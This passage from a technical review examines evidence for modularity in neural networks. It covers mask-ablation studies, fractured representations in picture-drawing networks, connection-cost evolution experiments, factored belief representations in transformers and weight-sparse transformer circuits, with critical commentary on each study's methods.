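One method freezes the trained weights and multiplies each weight $w_i$ by a switch $b_i$ that is either 0 or 1. It then trains the switches to preserve performance on a chosen function, with a penalty that encourages turning off as many as possible. The weights left on are enough to perform that function. Removing only those weights, which is called inverting the mask, shows whether the network can still perform other functions without them.

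One network was trained to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output, which suggests some specialisation. Another network was trained to compute two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. All sums were modulo 100, so a random guess is right 1% of the time.

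| Weights left in the network | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |

In a recurrent network, the figures in the last row were 2% and 100%. This is a very clean separation, but the two parts do the same job, because the network had learned addition twice.

Csordás and colleagues found the same lack of reuse in a network that learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change, and each task got a new one, but the tasks hardly shared the later layers until the network ran out of free weights. When the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for the old weights, the tasks did share later layers, so reuse was possible but ordinary training did not favour it. They attribute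 this to the need to send data from different places to the same weights and back again. In a standard network, the weights that route the data also transform it, and training rarely finds weights that route data without transforming it.

This should be easier for transformers, which apply the same weights at every position and use attention to move information between positions. But when the researchers also tested a transformer that turned commands such as "jump twice" into actions, masks trained on some combinations of commands removed weights that the network needed for other combinations, even though the same rules govern both. One weakness of this evidence is that training a mask is itself a search, which can find a sub-network that solves the narrower task in a way the full network doesn't.

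These networks were small, and their training did not reward using fewer weights. Current models may reuse more of their weights. In Han and colleagues' study, arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words used many of the same neurons. But the older study's argument implies that shared neurons don't prove that the computation is shared.

### Fractured and entangled representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as in the network that learned to add twice. It is entangled if behaviours that ought to be independent affect one another, for instance if changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees in the background. The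 ideal is a unified, factored representation, with one mechanism per concept and no interference between independent behaviours.

Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture. Recording each neuron's activation at every pixel gives a picture of what that neuron does, so a researcher can see the entire computation.

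The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew the chosen pictures, gradually adding neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each in standard layers without changing its computation. They then used gradient descent to train the same layered architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same picture.

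The evolved and trained networks produced almost identical pictures, but their neurons behaved differently. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, while in the trained one it appeared only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved networks opened the skull's mouth wider or swung the apple's stem around, while similar changes in the trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. Networks with the more common ReLU neurons looked just as disordered.

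Rotating a trained network's activations might make them look more orderly, but it can't make every direction in a layer symmetric unless the original neurons were already symmetric, because any sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric. Entanglement is harder to judge, because a rotation can hide a clean split between mouth and eyes just as it hides the paths in the two-path network. Kumar and colleagues found that principal components looked slightly more orderly and that changing weights along random directions still distorted the skull. But a random direction would mix the parts even if a clean split existed. Fitted subspaces, like those that separated tasks in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, would be a better test.

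The comparison also covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Training a network to draw one skull does not require it to learn that skulls are symmetric, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might change the outcome. People had selected the evolved networks over many generations, probably favouring those whose variations looked good, so it is unsurprising that changing their weights gives attractive results. In an earlier experiment, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a fixed picture, which suggests that the fixed target, rather than gradient descent, may cause the difference.

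Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same fault. Their example is that GPT-3 could count a mixture of pencils, pens and erasers but not one of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to count separately in each case. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues argue that more training may have covered the gap without joining the mechanisms. This is possible, since the output of the network trained to draw the skull also looks perfect. But if right and wrong answers are both compatible with fracture, behaviour can't show whether a model is fractured, and finding out requires looking inside it.

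Later experiments suggest that the disorder is common but not inevitable. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) scored networks by the share of weights that can be changed slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. The evolved networks scored 0.57 to 0.86. Trained networks scored zero after three standard kinds of pruning. They reached 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, and the scores peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Changing a weight that does nothing also leaves the picture recognisable, so the score partly measures robustness.

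*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but it had no neat controls for features such as the mouth or eyes.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two of the original authors and others, trains a second network to compress the first network's activations and rewards the first network for being easy to compress. With this addition, gradient descent produced a visibly more regular butterfly network, and a transformer learning division modulo 97 could solve unseen problems after about a twelfth as many training steps. So gradient descent can reach more orderly solutions to a fixed target, at least when training rewards order directly. But more regular activations are not necessarily better separated.

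### Agreement near decision boundaries

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, set a standard that a division of a classifier must meet. They argue that accuracy is too lenient a test, because most inputs are easy and a damaged network may still get them right. The difficult inputs lie near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the predicted class, so they test on the fifth of inputs with the smallest margin between the network's two highest scores.

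The method makes one component for each class by learning which neurons or channels to keep, with the weights frozen. The class whose component gives the highest score is the prediction. If $B$ is the set of low-margin inputs, $S_k$ the units in component $k$, and $S$ all the units, a division passes when

$$\frac{\#\{x\in B:\ \text{predictions differ}\}}{|B|}\le 0.1,\qquad \frac{|S_i\cap S_j|}{|S_i\cup S_j|}\le 0.5,\qquad \frac{|S_k|}{|S|}\le 0.7.$$

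The first condition requires the components together to agree with the original network. The other two stop the method from passing by producing several near-copies of that network. They are needed because a standard method that prunes individual weights disagreed with the original on only 1% of the low-margin inputs but used almost the same sub-network for every class, with an overlap of 0.99.

| Network and task | Disagreement (limit 0.1) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) | Result |
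|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry | 0.05 | 0.36 | Pass |
| BERT-small, 4 kinds of news story | 0.21 | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 images | Too high | Within limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 images | Too high | Within limit | Fail |

BERT is an older language transformer, ResNet a convolutional network and DeiT a transformer for images. Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely keep their decision boundaries when divided, while vision models often don't. Their explanation is that BERT stores the information about each class in a few units, whereas vision models spread it over features that many classes share. In the vision models, every setting that improved agreement also increased the overlap.

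The explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because only one of the two language tasks passed and both vision models were trained on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues suggest that the news task failed because each of its four classes is broader, though they acknowledge that the two text datasets differ in several other ways.

The one successful division also needs a better baseline. Each component kept half of the units, and two random halves of a network overlap by one third on average, so the largest overlap in this case, 0.36, is about what random choice would give. BERT may have separate units for each class, or it may have so many spare units that very different halves can perform the same task. Swapping the masks between classes would help to distinguish these two explanations. The components also varied in quality. The worst one disagreed with the original model on 51% of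 low-margin inputs for its class, but the division still passed because the combined prediction can make up for one component's errors.

The failures show only that this method found no division by class into whole neurons or channels at the chosen size. The networks could still divide along rotated directions, or into shared visual features such as edges and textures.

### Why the verdicts are compatible

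Csordás and colleagues also found weights in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on one class and barely affected the rest. This is consistent with the failures on the same dataset, because a network can have some weights that matter only for recognising trucks and still recognise trucks mainly with features it also uses for cars. Csordás and colleagues looked for weights exclusive to one class, while the other study required each class to be recognisable using a largely separate half of the network.

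The network that learned to add twice is modular by Simon's standard, because ablation shows that it has two independent parts, but fractured by Kumar and colleagues' standard, because it has two mechanisms for one operation. If both sums used a single adder, the network would no longer be fractured, but removing the mechanism for one sum would also damage the other.

| Study | Networks | Units | Functions named beforehand | What counts as success |
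|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Large language models | The most important neurons for each task | Four domains | More overlap and damage within domains than across |
| Csordás and colleagues | Small networks of several kinds | Individual weights | Operations, commands or classes | Separate weights for different functions, shared weights for the same one |
| Kumar and colleagues | Networks that draw one picture | All neurons, single weights | None, but people judged the features | One orderly mechanism per concept |
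| Lee and colleagues | Small classifiers | Neurons or channels | The output classes | Distinct components that agree with the original on hard inputs |

Han and colleagues' results deserve the most weight for claims about current language models, because only they intervened on models of that size. Their study provides little evidence on whether networks reuse what they learn, and the results from small networks give reason to doubt that they do. None of the four studies found parts without human guidance and then showed that those parts account for most of what a network does.

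### Questions to ask of a new claim

- Does "modular" mean that the parts specialise, that they work independently, or that the network reuses them? Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.
- What score would chance give? For overlap, calculate it from the size of the sets.
- How much of the network do the parts cover? Ask for the result at several thresholds, and be wary if the separation fades as more units come in.
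- Who chose the functions? A division is more convincing if it also predicts the damage to tasks that played no part in finding it.
- Do the tasks share a topic, a format or a type of answer? Look for a control that keeps these the same and changes the computation.
- Does one group of tasks dominate the average? Check each supposed part separately.
- If the result is negative, could the method have found a division at all, including one whose parts share all their neurons?
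- How close are the tested networks to the one of interest in size, architecture and training? A picture-drawing network can show that disorder is possible, but not how common it is in a language model.

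## What makes training produce separable parts

Training rewards a network only for its outputs, so if the network ends up with separable parts, something else must have favoured them. Biologists were the first to look for what that was. Organisms have distinct organs, but in the neural networks that researchers evolved on computers, nearly everything usually ended up connected to everything else.

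### Goals that change but share subproblems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules arise when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. They evolved small networks by mutating them and keeping the best performers. The networks had to report whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel grid both contained certain patterns. With this fixed goal, the networks did not become modular. When the goal switched every few generations between detecting patterns in both halves and detecting them in either half, Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

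The proposed mechanism is that modules shorten the search. If a new goal requires changes only in a module with a tenth of the weights, evolution has a tenth as many numbers to adjust. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear network with four weights can illustrate the idea:

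$$y_1 = a x_1 + b x_2, \qquad y_2 = c x_1 + d x_2.$$

Suppose the first goal is to turn the input (1,1) into the output (1,1). Any weights with $a+b=1$ and $c+d=1$ achieve this, and nearly all of them mix the inputs. The second goal is to turn (1,−1) into (1,−1), which requires $a-b=1$ and $c-d=-1$. Only $a=d=1$ and $b=c=0$ meets both goals, and with these weights each output depends on only one input. Switching back and forth between the goals therefore pushes the network towards the modular solution. The pixel task is harder because no network can satisfy "and" and "or" at once, so part of the network has to change at every switch.

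*Selection Theorems* (Callum McDougall, 2022), a series of online posts, describes a project by McDougall, Bushnaq and Griffin to find when selection produces modules. They first repeated the pixel experiment with a simpler rule for choosing which networks reproduce. Their networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, at any mutation rate or population size they tried.

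They suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour networks tuned to that particular switch, which need not be modular. To avoid this, they drew each new goal at random from a large set with the same subproblems, so that no goal came up twice. For example, a network could read two handwritten digits and report $a$ times the first plus $b$ times the second, with $a$ and $b$ changing during training. But they could not rule out that their search was unable to find the modular solutions. That seems quite possible, because another group got modules from alternating goals on the same task, as long as the goals changed at the right rate.

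The team also considered a cause that doesn't depend on changing goals. Modular solutions might be "broad", meaning that small changes to the weights do little harm, and training might tend to end up in broad regions. Early experiments on the pixel task were consistent with the first claim. The team also found that a modularity score based on weights and one based on gradients could give opposite results for whether the same network was modular, which makes any claim about causes harder to test.

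### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a simpler explanation. Connections in a brain take up space and energy, so evolution should favour networks with fewer and shorter ones, and such networks may be modular as a side effect. They kept the "left and right" goal fixed for 25,000 generations, selecting for performance alone in 50 trials and for both performance and a low total squared connection length in another 50. In the second set, they counted connection length only a quarter of the time so that performance would matter more.

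| Typical result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs fall in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from networks that had already mastered the first goal. The modular networks adapted much faster, although they had not been selected for adaptability.

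A search through possible networks helps explain the result. It found perfect solutions at almost every combination of connection cost and modularity, including high cost with low modularity, so selecting for performance alone does not push evolution toward modular networks. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, modularity rises as cost falls. Results were similar when cost was measured by the number of connections instead of their length. They were also similar when the positions of the inputs were scrambled, so the modules did not depend on the pixels from each side being grouped together.

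The cost also raised $Q$ on a task with no natural parts, though not to the level of the original task. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on. A connection cost can therefore make a network look modular even when the problem does not divide. The 56% is better evidence of useful modules than $Q$, because it is based on whether the division matches the subproblems.

Combining the connection cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Networks without the cost did not become hierarchical, even when the task was hierarchical.

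These networks were tiny and evolved by mutation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a rough counterpart in ordinary training. It shrinks weights but doesn't necessarily remove connections, and such penalties had inconsistent effects on clustering in Filan and colleagues' image classifiers.

### When the data favour separate neurons

The data can also affect whether a network keeps two quantities apart. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biological Inspired Representations*, proved that a weaker condition than statistical independence is enough for this separation, at least for one kind of network. The separation depends mainly on whether the extreme values of the quantities occur together.

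Their network encodes a list of quantities $s$, which they call sources, in neurons that can't have negative activations, and it must be possible to recover the sources exactly with a linear readout. Among all such codes, they look for the one with the smallest squared activations and weights. Suppose two sources have mean zero and are uncorrelated. A neuron that mixes them has the activation $z=s_1+s_2+b$, where the constant $b$ must be just large enough to keep $z$ from going negative. Two separate neurons have activations $s_1+b_1$ and $s_2+b_2$. The average squared activation is the variance plus the squared constant, and the variances are the same either way, so mixing uses less energy if

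$$b^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2.$$

Let each source be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The lowest value of $s_1+s_2$ is −2, so $b=2$, while $b_1=b_2=1$. The constants add a penalty of 4 for mixing the sources and 2 for separating them, so separate neurons are better. If the data instead contain only (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), the sources are still uncorrelated and each still reaches −1, but never at the same time. The lowest sum is now −1, so $b=1$, and the penalty is 1 for mixing and still 2 for separating.

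The general theorem allows for correlation and for any number of sources. With each source centred on zero and oriented so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum, the best code gives every neuron at most one source if and only if every way of mixing two or more sources with weights $w$ satisfies

$$\Big(\min_i\, w\cdot s^{(i)}\Big)^2+\sum_{j\ne k}w_jw_k\langle s_js_k\rangle \;>\; \sum_j\Big(w_j\min_i s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2.$$

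Here $i$ runs over the data points and the angle brackets denote an average. The coin tosses that agree 19 times out of 20, which made the two-path network look badly divided by mutual information, have a correlation of 0.9, but all four combinations still occur. For a mixture that adds $p$ times one source and subtracts $q$ times the other, with $p$ and $q$ positive, the left side is $(p+q)^2-1.8pq$, or $p^2+q^2+0.2pq$. This is larger than the right side, $p^2+q^2$, so separate neurons are still better. If the tosses never disagreed, the condition would fail and the best code would mix them.

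A single data point can therefore change the answer, as Dorrell and colleagues confirmed by removing one from a dataset. A real network may be less sensitive, because the theorem requires the code to be exact on every example, whereas training tolerates errors on rare ones.

They also tested non-linear networks, for which they had no proof. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When region and position were independent, different hidden neurons encoded each. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data mixed the two much more than removing combinations along the diagonal or correlating them without shrinking their range. The separation appeared only when training penalised activations and weights and kept activations from going negative.

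Those requirements limit how much the theory explains about current language models, because many have neurons that can be strongly negative and training rarely penalises activations. The theory also covers only which quantities get their own neurons. Quantities that it predicts will share neurons can still lie along separate directions, as they did in the tanh networks that Driscoll and colleagues studied.

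### Tracking several hidden processes

Training may favour separate directions even without a penalty on activations, because they can save a lot of space. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated artificial text from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process produces a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The transformer receives only the tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one stands for five symbols.

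To predict well, the model has to estimate the current state of each process from the tokens so far. Each process has a three-dimensional description, which one can think of as the probabilities of three possible states. A joint estimate gives a probability to every combination of states. There are $3^5=243$ combinations, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the estimate can vary in

$$3^5-1=242$$

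dimensions. If the model instead keeps a separate estimate for each process, it needs only two dimensions per process, because the third probability follows from the other two. The total is

$$5\times2=10.$$

The separate estimates lose nothing if the processes are conditionally independent. In this setting, that means that once the token is known, the estimate for each process can be updated without using the estimates for the others. In symbols, the matrix $T^{(x)}$ that updates the joint estimate after token $x$ is a product of smaller ones,

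$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_5^{(x)},$$

where $\otimes$ combines matrices that act on separate processes. The processes can still influence one another. In one experiment, they formed a chain in which the behaviour of each process depended on the symbols from those before it. The token reveals those symbols, so separate estimates still suffice.

Noise can break this condition. Suppose there are two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token that normally reports both correctly but is random 20% of the time. After the token (1,1), both bits are 1 with probability 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each bit on its own has a 0.9 chance of being 1. Storing only those two probabilities would give $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ for the chance that both are 1, which is too low. It would also lose the connection between the bits.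 If the first bit turns out to be 0, the token must have been noise, so the chance that the second is 1 falls to 0.5.

When the processes were independent, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations. By the same measure, separate estimates of each process would need 10 dimensions. A joint estimate would need 135 rather than the full 242, because its variance is spread unevenly across them. The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint estimate, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of room is unlikely to explain why the activations used so few.

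To find where the model represented each process, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which directions the activations moved in. The directions for the five processes spanned 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly. The vectors that represent the tokens were already divided this way before the first layer. The model also separated the processes when they formed a chain.

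The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, so that separate estimates were no longer accurate. In every case, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed near 10, but with more noise they later expanded. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a preference for separate estimates even when these make predictions worse. But separate estimates may just be the easiest large improvement, with the model learning smaller corrections later. Counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance could also miss those corrections if they account for little of it.

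Two older kinds of recurrent network gave partly similar results, but their activations spread over more dimensions as the networks grew.

The researchers built the data from parts that could be tracked separately. Natural text comes with no list of such parts, and nobody knows how often they can be tracked separately. If a text's topic, tone and grammar influence each other in ways that can't be inferred from the words, separate estimates would lose information. Shai and colleagues suggest that large models face even more pressure to save dimensions, which is plausible but untested here. They acknowledge that finding the directions without knowing the processes in advance will require new tools.

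Separate directions also don't imply that separate parts of the network compute them. In the two-path network, the paths lie at right angles but use the same two neurons. A transformer could likewise keep five estimates in five subspaces and update all of them with the same attention heads and neurons. These experiments measured where the information was, so they can't distinguish that arrangement from five independent mechanisms. Deleting one subspace, and then the weights that write to it, would be a more direct test.

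### Task groups early in language-model training

Han and colleagues found groups of neurons for different kinds of task in trained language models, but did not show how the groups formed. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch and measured its neurons at every early training step. For each of 14 tasks, they used attribution to find the most important 1% of neurons (983), and they tracked how many of these neurons the tasks shared.

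The clearest group involved two grammar tasks, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns, that test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "these". Before training, the tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, compared with about 1% by chance and 4.2% for the baseline that Li and Li chose. In the main run, the overlap jumped by 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and 15.4 points at step 80, and later reached 53 to 61%. A second run also had two jumps, at slightly different steps.

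The shared group's membership changed much more than its size. Only 165 neurons belonged to the group at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered and left it at least three times. No lasting groups formed for tasks about physical objects or other people's beliefs. The model was not yet getting better at these tasks, so Li and Li propose that groups form only in the areas a model is currently learning.

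The overlap before training can't reflect anything the network has learned, and it may come mostly from the prompts. In both grammar tasks, the paired prompts differ in the word just before the noun. In a third task, an adjective comes between that word and the noun, and its attribution in the first layer was exactly zero. Li and Li leave the cause open, but Pythia's design suggests one. Its first-layer neurons receive input only from the current token. If that token is the same adjective in both prompts, the neurons' activations can't differ. If it is "this" in one prompt and "these" in the other, the activations can differ, and both grammar tasks will pick out the neurons whose activations do.

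This is also a problem for the baseline, which is the average overlap between the adjective task and the other two. The adjective task had no top neurons in the first layer, where the other two had about 40% of theirs, so its overlap with them was bound to be low. An overlap 3.6 times this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the network starts out with a map of its later functions.

The growth during training is more interesting, but it also depends on the measurement. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their attribution, instead of counting only positive contributions, produced sets with a similarity of just 0.28 to the original ones, where 1 means identical. The second jump was 20.4 standard deviations relative to the calm early steps and 6.2 relative to the whole run. Li and Li did not vary the learning rate separately, so its role is uncertain. That two very similar grammar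 tasks came to share neurons is also little evidence about whether grammar and reasoning come to use different ones.

### Encouraging modules with distance

Researchers can also add a pressure towards modules on purpose. Filan and colleagues did this by penalising weights that were hard to cluster. In 2023, Liu, Gan and Tegmark, in *Seeing is Believing*, took the idea of connection cost more literally, in a method they called brain-inspired modular training. They gave every neuron a position in space and added a penalty to the loss of the form

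$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons, $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong connection is therefore cheap between neighbours and expensive between distant neurons.

Gradient descent can leave a neuron far from the neurons it works with, because moving its connections bit by bit would harm performance along the way. The method also swaps pairs of neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, whenever this lowers the penalty. A swap changes the layout but not the function the network computes. Without the swaps, the penalty often failed to produce a tidy network.

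In small networks, the method sent independent inputs along separate pathways and split formulas of the form $f(g(x),h(y))$ into visible sub-networks for $g$ and $h$. This is encouraging because the researchers didn't tell the network where to divide. But the tasks were simple, with parts people could recognise by eye, and it remained unclear whether the method could work for large language models.

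### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

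To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average activation. At the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance.

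The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another activates positively for a double quotation mark and negatively for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. The average falls as a list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. The complete model did make this mistake, which is good evidence for their account of the circuit because they had not used these inputs to find it.

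Small circuits are not necessarily modules, however. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, only 9 of which belong to the circuit. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Some of these connections may carry no signal during the task, but the circuits are not isolated groups with only a few links to the outside. Weight sparsity limits how many connections each neuron has but doesn't require them to stay within a group.

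Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with the same ability. For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a problem.

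Sparse activations seem to require a smaller increase in model size than sparse weights. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models, cutting the active neurons per block from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. The sparse models' neurons were also much easier to describe than those of a dense model with equal loss. But limiting the number of active neurons doesn't limit how many connections each neuron has, so it may do less to separate mechanisms.

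### Later tests of the sparse circuits

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though the result was less clear on a third. Drori then tested the circuit-finding method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but the model doesn't perform that task, so the method is partly building circuits of its own.

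Some nodes also behaved differently once the rest of the network was removed. One responded to male names in the complete model but to female names in the circuit. In another test, Drori looked for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only sentences where the names had different genders. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed, probably because they used the second name and chose the opposite pronoun.

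Drori concludes that the pruning method caused the problem and that the result is little evidence about sparse training itself. Drori mostly replaced the deleted activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition recommended deleting random or adversarial combinations of nodes instead, for the same reason that VPD does.

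Other researchers have avoided choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted single weights and had a language model write a rule for when each one mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if that recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most a quarter, and the result held on new text.

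Rules passed for 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models and for 9.6% in one of Drori's. They passed for only 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and for 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights more meaningful, and this result holds whether or not Drori's criticism of pruning is right. Still, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each sparse model had no rule that passed.

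### From a divided network to an ordinary one

If a network can be trained to divide into separable parts, a divided solution exists, but ordinary training may not find it. Clune and colleagues found networks with and without modules that performed the same task perfectly, so what a network does is not enough to tell us how it is organised. The picture-drawing networks trained by gradient descent, whose representations are fractured and entangled, are another example.

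There is some evidence that sparse and dense language models solve problems in similar ways. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, and both kinds of model did poorly on largely the same tokens. But attention heads can easily average over the context, so two models could both fail on long lists even if they organise the rest of the computation quite differently.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for predicting colons at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model uses directions related to the sparse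 model's signals, but not that it computes them with matching circuits, especially since training had pushed the two models to correspond.

Individual units may match poorly even when two networks compute nearly the same thing. In the dense block that Korznikov and colleagues trained to imitate their sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, so the dense neurons did not have the same roles as the sparse ones.

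In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a new model as a drawback of the method, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead looks for sparse factors in the weights of an already trained model, so conclusions about one network don't have to be applied to another.

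A sparse model is most useful here as a source of specific guesses about dense models. For example, the bracket circuit suggests that a dense model may have a direction that carries the average number of opening brackets. Researchers can test this by changing the value along that direction and seeing whether the model closes the list differently. If it does, the evidence comes from the dense model itself, so it doesn't matter that the guess came from a network trained under a different constraint.
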